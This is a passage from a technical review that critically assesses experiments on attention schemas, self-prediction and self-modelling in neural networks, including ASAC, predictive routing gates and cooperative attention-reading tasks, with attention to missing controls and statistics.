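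Their design closely resembles an older one from research on memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied agents that respond only to their current input but have extra actions for switching memory bits on and off, which changes their next input. In one of their problems, a cart travels back and forth between a loading place and an unloading place. In between, it can't see whether it is loaded, so it doesn't know which way to go. The cart can solve this with one bit, which it switches on at the unloading place and off at the loading place. It travels right while the bit is on and left while the bit is off.

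*The act of remembering* (2020) gives the general principle that, if the external memory is expressive enough, the best policy using only the current input and the memory is also the best policy overall. An agent without internal memory should therefore benefit from almost anything it can write on if its task depends on the past.

Even marks that an agent makes unintentionally can help. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. In one experiment, agents that left a visible, slowly fading trail earned more reward than agents that left none, at nearly every network size. Over thirty runs, trail-leaving agents with 256 weights per action did at least as well as a larger agent that left no trail. The reward did not encourage agents to make or follow a trail. Martin and colleagues conclude that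 the environment had taken over part of the work of the agents' memory.

Applying this to Piefke and colleagues' square is an inference, but the square could easily have stored other things. It drops one row at every step whatever the agent chooses, so its row indicates how many steps have passed. It starts at the window's position, which is also the ball's, so its column could record where the ball came from or which way it was heading. The decoding results can't rule this out, because the trained agent kept its window on the ball for 97% of steps. A record of where the ball had been would therefore also indicate, fairly accurately, where the window was.

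The hard-wired square is better evidence for a self-model. It could show only the window's current position, yet the agent with it scored as well as the agent with a free square and far better than the agent without one. Showing an agent where its window is must therefore be enough for it to play this game well, even if it sees only one frame at a time. It could simply step the window towards the target, which needs no memory. It is unclear whether the agent with the free square reached the same solution.

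The two interpretations also overlap. An agent has a self-model if it uses a notepad to record where it has moved its attention, but a memory of its surroundings if it records the ball's path. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether the square follows the window or the ball when the window has lost the ball. They could also push the window aside mid-game. A square that represents attention should help the agent notice or adjust to the change, whereas a record of the ball should be unaffected.

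Another test would be to give the agent its memory back. If the square then stopped helping, its value had come from storing the past. Wilterson and Graziano's results suggest that memory alone might not be enough, because their agents could see all the earlier frames and still failed without a display. But those agents' networks had only 200 units per layer. Piefke and colleagues' network was five times as wide and also failed without a square, but it had no memory. Neither paper tried a wide network with a memory, the agent most likely to manage without a self-model. Piefke and colleagues name network size and memory as the factors to study next.

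They also point out how much they helped their agent. They gave it a square the same size as the window, started the square in the same place and allowed it the same three moves. An agent with a hundred unstructured memory cells would have to discover all of this for itself, and they propose testing one. In their game, attention does not reduce the noise outside the window, whereas in the brain it suppresses activity elsewhere. Such suppression could make the focus of attention easier to find and a schema less valuable. Distracting objects outside the focus might have the opposite effect.

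### Other systems that know where they are looking

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) already included feeding an agent the position of its own gaze as a routine part of the design. The paper describes a network that views an image through a series of small glimpses and chooses where to look next. One part of the network processes the pixels in the glimpse, another processes the glimpse's coordinates, and the network adds the two results together. It needs the coordinates because the pixels alone don't indicate where in the image the glimpse was taken.

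In *Mind the GAP*, Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024) gave positions a larger role. Their system looks in turn at the parts of an image that differ most from their surroundings, and passes on one sequence of what it saw and another of where it looked. In one version, the network combines the locations of the glimpses and uses their visual contents only to set how much weight each glimpse gets. This suits questions about relations, such as whether two shapes are the same, because the layout of the glimpses can stay similar when the shapes are unfamiliar.

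The system outperformed earlier models on several tests of visual reasoning and needed fewer training examples. Kolner and colleagues compared it with networks that received the whole image as patches labelled with their positions. That comparison tests the whole method of looking in glimpses, so it doesn't show that the locations alone caused the improvement.

Their system also doesn't learn to control its attention. A fixed formula chooses each glimpse, and a mask then stops the system from returning to areas it has already visited. The mask records the system's past attention and affects where it looks next, but the designers wrote that rule themselves. The experiment therefore bears on a different benefit of knowing where one is looking, namely that it helps one interpret what one sees.

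Later papers sometimes describe the catch experiments loosely. *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a 2026 position paper by Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, cites both experiments among studies in which an attention schema improved performance in "cooperative tasks". In both experiments an agent played alone, so they provide no evidence about cooperation.

Graziano's own group has since moved from the spotlight game to the kind of attention that transformers use. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that the earlier studies attracted little interest, because a movable window that removes noise is not a kind of attention that mainstream machine learning uses.

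## Networks that predict and edit their own attention

A transformer spreads its attention over many items at once as a set of weights, which it computes anew for every input, so there is no single window whose position an agent could mark on a display. A self-model of this attention has to represent the whole pattern of weights, and controlling attention means changing that pattern. Liu and colleagues built such a self-model for *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* and compared several ways of connecting it to the rest of the agent.

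### Predicting attention and switching parts of it off

Their agents see a small colour image of their surroundings. The network cuts the image into patches, computes a key and a value from each, and uses the average patch as its only query. Each patch therefore gets one attention score, and the output, h₁, is the average of the values weighted by those scores. In a plain agent, h₁ goes straight to the policy network, which picks a move.

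The self-model is a recurrent network, which at each time step blends its previous state with a new candidate:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) nₜ + zₜ hₜ₋₁

Here nₜ is the candidate, which depends on the current input and the previous state, and zₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous state to keep. If zₜ stayed at 0.9, about a third of the state from ten steps ago would remain.

The recurrent network's output, h₂, has two uses. The agent turns it into a prediction, h₁′, of the attention output that will reach the policy. An auxiliary loss penalises the squared error of that prediction:

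(h₁′ − h₁)²

Liu and colleagues call this a contrastive loss, but a contrastive loss normally also pushes predictions away from wrong answers, and this formula has no such term.

The agent also uses h₂ to control its attention. Two small networks, an activator and a suppressor, turn h₂ into a mask with a 1 or 0 for each attention score, and the agent multiplies the scores by the mask. If three patches have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, the second patch no longer contributes to the output. Networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, which don't work on an all-or-nothing choice. The mask therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, which draws each 1 or 0 at random from learned odds and uses a smooth approximation when adjusting the networks' weights.

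The prediction and the mask both come from h₂, but the mask doesn't use the prediction. An agent could therefore learn a useful mask even if it predicted its attention badly.

### Five arrangements

Liu and colleagues compared this design with four others, all based on relationships between attention and its "internal control" proposed in the cognitive science literature.

| Arrangement | What reaches the policy | Recurrent module? |
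|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention and control are the same | Output of attention | No |
| 2. Control comes before attention | Output of attention, applied to what the module produces | Yes |
| 3. Attention comes before control | Output of the module, applied to what attention produces | Yes |
| 4. Attention and control are independent | Both outputs, computed in parallel | Yes |
| 5. Attention schema | Output of attention, which the module predicts and masks | Yes |

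Arrangements 2 to 5 use the same recurrent module design, which partly controls for size. If arrangement 5 outperforms arrangements 2, 3 and 4, the presence of that module can't by itself explain the difference. However, arrangement 5 also has extra layers for the prediction and the mask, and an extra training signal.

The first arrangement, the baseline, is a much weaker comparison. Without the module, it has fewer parameters and no memory. Its agents see only part of their surroundings, so remembering what has just gone out of view could help them even without a self-model.

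The researchers also tested four variants of the fifth arrangement, whose standard form they number 5.4:

- 5.1 has no mask, so the agent predicts its attention without controlling it.
- 5.2 applies the mask to the probabilities of the agent's actions.
- 5.3 applies the mask to the output of attention rather than to the scores.
- 5.5 gives the policy the predicted attention output instead of the real one.

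Versions 5.4 and 5.5 did best. Liu and colleagues describe 5.4 as the only version in which control acts on attention itself. If so, version 5.5 did about as well without controlling attention, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from that control.

A more serious gap is that no variant keeps the mask but drops the prediction. Such an agent would have a memory that switches attention scores on and off, but it would not be trained to model its own attention. If it performed as well as 5.4, the self-model would be unnecessary.

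### Ghosts and mazes

In the first task, GhostRun, a team of agents moves among trees, obstacles and randomly wandering ghosts. At each step, every agent loses a point for each ghost in any team member's view, plus one point for the step itself. In the second, MazeCleaners, two agents clean a 13-by-13 maze and share a reward for each part they clean. Agents in both tasks learn by proximal policy optimisation, which Piefke and colleagues later used.

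Liu and colleagues trained each design with ten random seeds in GhostRun. They compared rewards over the last 100 of 1,000 episodes, in both the training environment and a changed one. They also ran a version that added a ghost every 50 episodes, and repeated the main comparison in MazeCleaners, where agents in the changed environment started in random places. The attention schema came first in both tasks. But Liu and colleagues described its advantages as "marginal" and, at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, called the results preliminary.

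Chance could produce a small lead here. If five equally good designs each had ten runs, the best of the five averages would typically be nearly 0.4 run-to-run standard deviations above the true mean. But the researchers had named the fifth design in advance as the most promising, and if all five were equally good, a particular design would come first in two independent tasks about one time in 25. The ranking is therefore some evidence that the design is better, but not that the benefit is large or that it comes from the self-model.

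The experiments also don't show that the agents modelled each other's attention. In GhostRun, an agent that just got better at noticing ghosts would raise the whole team's reward. Liu and colleagues leave that question to future work and say their module is "still far from" a rich model of attention. Normandale and colleagues nevertheless describe the agents as having "a direct visual signal" of their own and each other's attention, although the agents saw only their surroundings.

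Graziano's group later adapted the architecture to classify photographs, giving the prediction task 5% of the weight in training. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that networks with and without a schema did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.73), but that the schema affected how well networks could judge one another's attention.

### Compressing attention into codes

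Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put a different kind of schema inside the transformer. Their module is a vector-quantised autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The vector-quantised kind replaces the compressed version with the nearest entry in a fixed-size list, called a codebook, before rebuilding.

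An ordinary transformer layer first computes its attention scores, Z = QKᵀ/√dₖ. ASAC compresses Z with an encoder, replaces the result with the nearest entry in a codebook learned during training, and uses a decoder to reconstruct the scores from that entry as Ẑ. The layer then adds Ẑ to Z and applies softmax to the sum. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the codebook has 256 entries of 64 numbers each.

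The loss has three parts:

L = L_task + λ (L_recon + L_VQ), with λ = 0.01

L_task measures errors on the main task, such as assigning a low probability to the correct class. L_recon is the average squared difference between Z and Ẑ, so it rewards a faithful copy of the attention scores. L_VQ keeps the encoder and the codebook in step:

L_VQ = ‖sg[zₑ] − e‖² + β ‖zₑ − sg[e]‖²

Here zₑ is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term therefore moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the second moves the output towards the entry. Saxena and colleagues set β, the relative weight of the second term, to 1. Because λ is so small, the network's copy of the attention scores can become less accurate during training if that helps with the main task.

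### Where ASAC helped and where it didn't

Saxena and colleagues trained small image transformers from scratch, mostly with three seeds each. The versions with ASAC learned faster and were more accurate on a range of ordinary classification tasks. In other experiments, each network had to learn more than one task and received a label identifying which one to do.

| Tasks | Baseline accuracy | Best ASAC accuracy |
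|---|---|---|
| Triangles: two questions about clusters of dots | 78.66% | 96.71% |
| Sort-of-CLEVR: two kinds of question about coloured shapes | 63.15% | 73.23% |
| MNIST: odd or even, and prime or composite, digits | 96.78% | 97.35% |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN: everyday objects and house numbers | 85.94% | 86.58% |
| ODIR-5K: eight labels for photographs of eyes | 83.44% | 83.46% |

The last column somewhat favours ASAC because it gives the best result from three versions, which differ in where they received the task label, while the baseline had only one version. On the eye photographs, the other two versions scored 75.60% and 79.32%, both well below the baseline. The result on the coloured shapes is uncertain because scores varied by about seven percentage points between runs.

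The improvement on Triangles is too large to dismiss in this way. The network there has two tasks, deciding whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle and deciding whether most of the clusters are in the upper half of the image. If the tasks were equally common, a network that always got the second, easier one right and guessed on the first would score about 75%. The baseline may therefore have hardly learned to recognise equilateral triangles, while ASAC did learn to. That would be an advantage, but it might reflect how hard this one problem is to learn more than how attention works in general.

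To test the module on language tasks, Saxena and colleagues put it in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pre-trained model, and used five seeds. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one text follows from another, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4%. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the gain is about ten more correct answers. On STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings went from 0.8644 to 0.8651, a negligible change (p = 0.58).

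Some of the other language results are hard to interpret. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, accuracy rose from 89.86% to 90.52%, with a reported p-value of 0.0001. But the baseline's scores varied by about one percentage point between runs, and an ordinary t-test on five runs with those averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.2. The two models may also have had unequal starting points. Taken literally, the paper's description means that the baseline started with a randomly initialised last layer, while the ASAC model started with pre-trained weights everywhere except in the new module.

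The researchers also tested the image networks on adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause a mistake. One of these, the fast gradient sign method, makes a single change in a direction that increases the network's error. At every strength of this attack, ASAC did worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10 and better on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. On two other datasets, it did better against weak attacks and worse against strong ones.

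ASAC beat the baseline on all four datasets under projected gradient descent, an attack that makes many small changes to the input instead of one. This is surprising because the repeated attack is normally stronger. The attack chooses each change by following the slope of the network's error, but ASAC picks the nearest codebook entry, which is a sudden jump with no slope. ASAC may therefore have made harmful changes harder to find without reducing the damage they do.

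### Was the baseline large enough?

The ASAC module adds parameters, so Saxena and colleagues made the baseline wider to compensate. On Triangles, for example, the baseline represents each patch with 528 numbers and the ASAC network with 256. According to the appendix, the two networks had almost the same number of parameters in all the vision experiments, so size is unlikely to explain the improvement on Triangles.

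In the mixed task with objects and house numbers, however, the ASAC networks must have been larger than the baseline, because they were wider (312 to 320 numbers against 300) and also had the extra module. The statement about size also doesn't cover the language experiments.

A wider transformer controls only for size, so it doesn't show what the module would contribute if it weren't trained to reconstruct attention for the current image. Researchers could test this by keeping the module and removing the reconstruction loss, or by training it to reconstruct the attention scores from a different image.

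### What the codes reveal

Saxena and colleagues also argue that ASAC allocates its resources according to the task. They counted how often the network used each codebook entry for each task and compared the counts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.0052 for objects and house numbers, and ranged from 0.21 to 1.0 for the eight eye conditions. They take these results as evidence that the network used different codes for different tasks and reused the same codes for similar ones.

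The first result has a simpler explanation. Photographs of objects look different from photographs of house numbers, so they would probably produce different attention scores, and hence different codes, even in a network that did not use the task label. The Triangles experiment would be a better test because both of its tasks use the same images.

A high p-value isn't evidence that two distributions are the same, since the test may have too little data to detect a difference. The test is also poorly suited to codebooks. If it compares the codes' numbers, the result depends on how the codes were arbitrarily numbered. If it compares how often codes occur, two tasks could use entirely different codes and still look identical, as long as their most common codes were equally common.

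Using fewer or different codes also saves no computation, because the network still computes every attention score for every image and then runs the autoencoder as well. To test whether the codes affect allocation, researchers could swap the code for one task with the code for another and see whether the network's attention shifts accordingly.

### Is a compressed copy a self-model?

ASAC has some features of an attention schema. The chosen code describes the layer's current attention but, like Graziano's cartoon sketch, leaves out most of the detail. The reconstruction then changes the attention that the layer applies.

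Saxena and colleagues' decoder only rebuilds scores that the layer has just computed, although they say it predicts. It doesn't forecast where attention will go next or what effect a change would have. In this respect it resembles the display in Wilterson and Graziano's game of catch, but that display was exact and gave the agent information it would otherwise have had to work out.

ASAC adds the reconstructed scores, Ẑ, to the original scores, Z, which raises a further doubt. If the reconstruction were perfect, this would double every score. With two items scoring 1 and 0, doubling raises the first item's attention weight from 73% to 88%. A perfect self-model would therefore only concentrate attention more sharply on whatever already had the most, which multiplying the scores by a constant could also do. Any other effect must come from differences between the copy and the original.

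Those differences could still be useful. Forcing a signal through a limited set of codes can remove noise, which might explain why ASAC did better on corrupted images. But it would also remove noise from other signals in the network. If a codebook on the values helped as much as one on the attention scores, the benefit would come from compression rather than modelling attention.

### A similar design with more controls

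Some later research looks for similar abilities in existing models instead of building them in. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) compare a language model's occasional recovery from artificial distraction to the control of attention. They did not add a schema to the model.

Lin (2026), in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, did build in something close to one, and ran several of the controls missing from the experiments on attention schemas. The language model has 157.5 million parameters and regulates its computation rather than its attention. In each of its last four layers, half of the tokens (words or pieces of words) go through the full version of one processing step, and the other half go through a reduced version that uses about 3% as much computation.

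A gate selects which tokens get the full version. The plain gate scores each token directly from the model's hidden state. The predictive gate forecasts what the full and low-compute versions would each produce for the token, then scores it from those forecasts. An auxiliary loss trains the forecasts to match the actual results. The predictive gate therefore has a predictive self-model and uses it for control.

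Over three seeds, the model reached a slightly lower loss with the predictive gate than with the plain gate (5.0614 against 5.0636). It also learned faster, reaching a loss of 5.065 in about 12,700 training steps, compared with about 14,200 for the plain gate. But in a single run, a plain gate with slightly more parameters than the predictive one closed about half of the gap in the lowest loss.

Lin then removed the auxiliary loss. The forecasts for the full and lower-compute versions became almost identical, and the model did clearly worse than with the plain gate. In another test, Lin kept the auxiliary loss but shuffled the targets, so that each forecast had to match the result for some other token. The lowest loss rose to about 5.0644, no better than with the plain gate. During the first half of training, however, the predictive gate kept almost nine-tenths of its lead in average loss.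 Most of the early benefit therefore came from predicting some result, whether or not it was the token's own.

Even the rest of the benefit depended on how Lin trained the gates. Lin had also trained both on estimates of how much each token would gain from the full version. Those estimates assumed that every token would get the full version in all later layers, but only half did. Without this training signal, both gates improved and the predictive gate no longer did better than the plain one (its loss was 5.0597, against 5.0589 for the plain gate). The self-model had probably been compensating for the misleading estimates, and removing them solved the same problem with fewer resources.

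## How learning to predict itself changes a network

Training a network to predict its own activity could improve the network even if nothing uses the predictions. In Lin's language model, most of the early benefit of the predictive gate remained when each forecast had the wrong target. Self-prediction may help by making a network simpler. Simpler networks often do better on new examples because they have less room to memorise quirks of their training examples. Researchers call training pressure towards simplicity regularisation, and the usual kind, weight decay, penalises large weights. If self-prediction is another kind, some of the benefits of self-models may not come from control.

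Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, including Graziano, proposed this explanation in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) and tested it on three classification tasks.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

They gave ordinary classifiers an extra set of outputs, which had to match the activity of the network's own hidden units. The combined loss was:

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖²

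L_c is the classification loss, a is the list of activations of the n chosen units, and â is the network's prediction of them. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts.

Both â and a depend on the network's connections, so training can lower the second term by improving the prediction or by changing the activity. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for half of the images and 6 for the other half, and the prediction has to be the same for every image. The best prediction is 4, with a squared error of 4. If the two activations move to 3 and 5, the error drops to 1, although the prediction is still 4. Premakumar and colleagues expected training to both improve the prediction and change the activity, and they expected the change in activity to make networks simpler.

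In two of the three tasks, the network "predicts" its current state rather than a future one. The final layer receives the hidden layer's activations as input and has to output the same numbers, so it could succeed by copying them.

The design also suggests how the simplification might start. Let a be the hidden layer's activations, W the connections from the hidden layer to the extra outputs, and I the connections that would copy a perfectly. Ignoring constant terms, the error is (W − I)a. W is random at the start of training, so the error is roughly proportional to a, and shrinking the activations is an easy way to reduce it. The extra loss would therefore act at first much like an ordinary penalty on activity, and this effect would fade as W approached I. This is an inference from the formula, and Premakumar and colleagues did not measure it.

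### Measuring how simple a network is

Premakumar and colleagues removed the extra outputs before measuring anything, so that all the networks they compared had the same structure. One of their measures was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer. A narrow spread means many weights are near zero and the network largely ignores the corresponding inputs. This measure is crude because, in many networks, doubling every activation in the hidden layer and halving every final weight leaves the output unchanged but halves the spread.

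Their other measure, the real log canonical threshold, is also called the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain it in terms of volume. Around a trained network's weights, there is a region of other settings that work almost as well, with a loss within some small tolerance ε of the trained network's. In the simplest case, the volume of this region follows

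V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance then costs about λ extra bits of precision in specifying the weights.

Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then λ is 1, and halving the tolerance halves the volume. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance leaves about 84% of the volume. Many more combinations of weights work nearly as well in the second case, so the weights don't need to be set as precisely. In classical statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, so researchers often treat λ as an effective parameter count.

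Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient for a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress without losing performance.

### Digits, photographs and film reviews

Premakumar and colleagues trained each version of each network ten times. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used hidden layers of 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, they used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an added hidden layer. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews, they used a small text network to classify whether each review was positive.

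| Task | Weight on self-prediction | Spread of final weights | Learning coefficient | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 to 50 | Narrower, mostly more so at higher weights | Lower, and more so at higher weights | No gain |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 to 2 | Narrower, with no steady trend | Lower, and more so at higher weights | No gain |
| IMDB | 100 or 500 | Narrower, and more so at the higher weight | Lower, and more so at the higher weight | Slight gain, mainly at 500 |

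The most persuasive of these results is that the learning coefficient was lower on all three tasks when the emphasis on self-prediction was greater. That would be an odd coincidence if self-prediction had no effect on the coefficient.

The benefit to the main task is much less clear. Accuracy on MNIST was already close to 100% without self-prediction, which left little room for improvement, but accuracy on the harder photographs did not rise either. On MNIST, the networks with 64 and 128 hidden units no longer learned to recognise digits reliably at self-prediction weights of 20 and 50, presumably because the extra task dominated training. Premakumar and colleagues set aside the anomalous learning coefficients of these networks, since training had not reached a good solution around which to measure them.

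### A problem with the measurement

That last difficulty may also affect the networks that did not break down. Researchers can rarely calculate λ exactly, so they estimate it by nudging the trained weights at random and recording how far the loss rises:

λ̂ = (N / log N) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Here N is the number of training examples. The method assumes that training has stopped at a minimum of the loss. But Premakumar and colleagues trained their networks on the combined loss and then estimated λ for the classification loss alone. A minimum of the combined loss isn't generally a minimum of the classification loss.

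Suppose that two networks have equally flat surroundings, with an average classification loss of 0.05 nearby. The baseline's own loss is 0.02, so its complexity estimate is proportional to 0.03. The self-predicting network has given up a little classification performance and has a loss of 0.03, so its estimate is proportional to 0.02. It appears a third simpler only because it stopped further from the minimum. Giving self-prediction more weight would move it further still and lower the estimate more, which would look like a dose effect. Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a classifier can give the same answers with less confidence, which raises its loss.

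The narrower weights might also result from less complete learning, if final-layer weights spread out as a classifier becomes more confident. Comparing networks with the same classification loss would help settle both questions.

The estimates also depend on how far the random nudges can move the model. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), changing only the procedure's settings changed the estimate for the same trained model. Premakumar and colleagues chose their settings partly by eye. They report one group of settings per task, so comparisons within a task are reasonable. However, they acknowledge that a standard check on the sampling gave lower values than they expected.

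Even a real drop in the learning coefficient would not be specific to self-prediction. Lau and colleagues lowered it in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by raising the learning rate, using smaller batches of examples or increasing momentum (how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones). Those changes also raised accuracy on new images, which self-prediction did not. Premakumar and colleagues did not compare self-prediction with weight decay or with predicting something other than the network itself, so their experiments can't show whether the effects depend on the network predicting itself.

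### Does the network have to predict itself?

Some later experiments come closer to answering this because they put similar pressure on a network without giving it anything it could use as a self-model. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder to compress and rebuild a network's activity. They trained the network to do its task while keeping its activity easy for the autoencoder to rebuild. They rescaled the activations first, so that the network could not succeed just by shrinking them.

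One task was division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems quickly memorises that half but begins to solve the other half only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. The typical run took 98,000 training steps to reach this point with weight decay alone, while the fastest version that also used an autoencoder for the attention weights took 8,000. These figures exclude the work of training the autoencoder.

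In that version, the autoencoder learned only from the activity it could already reconstruct best. When it learned from all of the activity, the transformer needed 38,000 steps. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder that adapts to irregular activity puts less pressure on the network to make that activity regular. If so, fitting the autoencoder to all of the network's activity reduces the benefit, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the benefit came from accurate self-knowledge.

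They also tried autoencoders with fixed random weights, which learned nothing about the network. Two of the four arrangements still shortened training considerably, to 41,000 and 33,000 steps. A third made almost no difference, and in the fourth only one run in eight succeeded within 150,000 steps. Pressure to be compressible can therefore help a lot on its own, but it can also prevent learning.

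In *Gaussian Neural Networks*, Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026) found a similar trade-off on ordinary tasks. Their networks learn what range of activity to expect from each hidden unit, and an extra loss penalises activity outside that range. The simpler of their two versions beat a standard network on nine of ten datasets, often by very little (27.8% against 27.6% on one set of photographs with 100 classes), and tied on the tenth. Performance on those photographs collapsed when the penalty weight was 0.5 or more, much as it did in Premakumar and colleagues' smallest networks.

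The choice of prediction target matters to some extent. For example, random extra targets brought no significant improvement in *ALOHA* (2019). Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, compared self-prediction with a more informative alternative. They trained transformers to predict their own next hidden state from the current one and the next token. They treated the target as fixed during training, so a network could not reduce its error by directly moving the target towards the prediction.

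Learning to predict its own hidden states made a transformer's representation more compact. After training on taxi routes through Manhattan, a standard transformer's hidden states had an effective dimension of about 160, compared with 53 for the self-predicting one. With random detours, the self-predicting transformer completed 95% of its routes legally, compared with 85% for the standard one. But a transformer that predicted several upcoming turns instead of its own states did almost as well, with an effective dimension of 58 and the same 95%.

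Self-prediction had a clearer advantage in a puzzle where the transformer had to combine given numbers to reach a target. When the extra loss was for predicting one step ahead, the transformer solved 54.8% of puzzles with self-prediction and 39.2% with token prediction, while a standard transformer solved 33.1%. At eight steps ahead, it solved 58.7% with self-prediction and 57.3% with token prediction. A network's next state may therefore be an unusually rich target, since it contains information about more than the next token, but predicting tokens further ahead gave nearly all of the same benefit.

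### Judging another network's attention

Premakumar and colleagues speculate that a network that becomes easier for itself to predict also becomes easier for others to predict, which makes it a better partner. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano tested this in *Improving How Agents Cooperate* (2024, revised August 2025), also titled *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used the design that Liu and colleagues introduced, in which a recurrent module predicts attention and switches parts of it off.

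Farrell and colleagues first trained networks to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then used some of these networks as "senders". For each of 730 test photographs, they saved a sender's attention scores and a shuffled copy of them. Other networks, the "receivers", had to learn to tell the real scores from the shuffled ones. Each receiver had learned to classify a different pair of categories from its sender, and only its final block could change while it learned the new task.

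| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Schema | 80.9% |
| Schema | No schema | 70.6% |
| No schema | Schema | 54.6% |
| No schema | No schema | 52.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. A schema in the sender added 22 percentage points, averaged over both kinds of receiver. A schema in the receiver added about six, nearly all of them when the sender had one too. With an ordinary sender, the receiver's schema added only 1.8 points, about the size of the uncertainty in that difference. Learning a schema therefore helped a network mainly to read attention produced by a network of the same design, and did not clearly make it better at reading attention in general.

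The sender's large effect may come from how Farrell and colleagues saved the attention scores rather than from self-prediction. They saved the raw scores for senders without a schema, but for senders with one they saved the scores after the module's mask had set some of them to exactly zero. If the mask tends to zero scores in similar places from one photograph to the next, the zeros form a recognisable pattern that shuffling breaks up. A receiver could then tell real attention from shuffled attention by the zeros alone.

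This is an inference, since Farrell and colleagues did not test the mask separately, but it would be fairly easy to check. They could save the schema senders' scores before the mask, or train senders with a mask but no loss for predicting attention. They could also apply a fixed pattern of zeros to an ordinary sender's scores. If receivers then found that sender's attention easy to recognise too, the mask alone would be enough to produce the effect.

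### The test against added complexity

The networks with a schema had extra parts, so Farrell and colleagues considered whether greater complexity might explain their results. They reasoned that, if it did, those networks should also be better at classifying photographs, but they were no better on their original categories or after the final block was retrained on a new pair (p = 0.46). Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema specifically helps with tasks that involve attention.

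These are weak null results. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Farrell and colleagues calculate a power of 0.06 for the original categories and 0.11 for the new ones, assuming effects as small as those they observed. At the usual 5% threshold, a test has a 5% chance of a positive result even when there is no effect, so 0.06 is close to the minimum. But these figures add little to the p-values, because a small observed difference always produces low power.

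The tests could have missed effects smaller than a Cohen's d of around 0.8, because the reported statistics imply only about 27 measurements per group. The true difference in classification could plausibly be half a standard deviation in either direction. The sender's schema changed accuracy by roughly two standard deviations, so a general benefit of complexity could explain that change only if it were much larger in the attention task than in classification. A general benefit could explain much of the receiver's effect, which is smaller.

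Retraining on new photographs also tests only whether complexity helps a network learn a second task, which is what receivers do. It can't show whether extra parts make a sender's attention easier to recognise. Testing that would require a network with the module and mask but no prediction loss, a comparison also missing from Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Colouring a picture together

In their last experiment, Farrell and colleagues had pairs of networks colour in the same picture. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without knowing the other's current choice, although they could see what each had coloured before. They shared a reward:

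R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Overlap sharply reduces the score. A turn with 100 new pixels earns 50 points without overlap, but only about 2.8 points with ten overlapping pixels.

Farrell and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times for each kind of pair. Averaged over training, pairs with two schemas earned a reward of 2.04, pairs with one earned 1.91 and pairs with none earned 1.76, which is the order the researchers had predicted. The average overlap was 54.5 pixels with two schemas, 54.9 with one and 57.8 with none.

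Farrell and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the schema making a network more predictable to its partner. Their evidence comes from the mixed pairs, in which the network with a schema settled on colouring few pixels while its partner coloured more and more as training went on. They infer that the partner had learned where the schema network would colour, but not the reverse.

The partner may not have needed to predict anything. If one network colours little, the other can colour a lot with a low risk of overlap, wherever the first network's pixels are. Two networks could also avoid overlap by settling into different parts of the picture. In the pairs with two schemas, both networks eventually coloured more pixels while overlapping less, which suggests better coordination, but a fixed division of the picture would produce the same result. Training a probe to predict each network's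 next choice from the previous turns would test directly whether networks with schemas were easier to predict.

The complexity test used only photograph classification, so it doesn't cover this game either. The networks without a schema also lacked the recurrent module and the mask, either of which could matter more when a network has to act over many turns.

### Simplicity, coordination and control

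Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers ran the same computation on every digit, photograph or review, so none of them had to allocate resources. Urdshals and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler network could be compressed further, which might still save resources. But an engineer would compress the network once, after training, whereas an agent that controls its own resources has to keep deciding where to use them.

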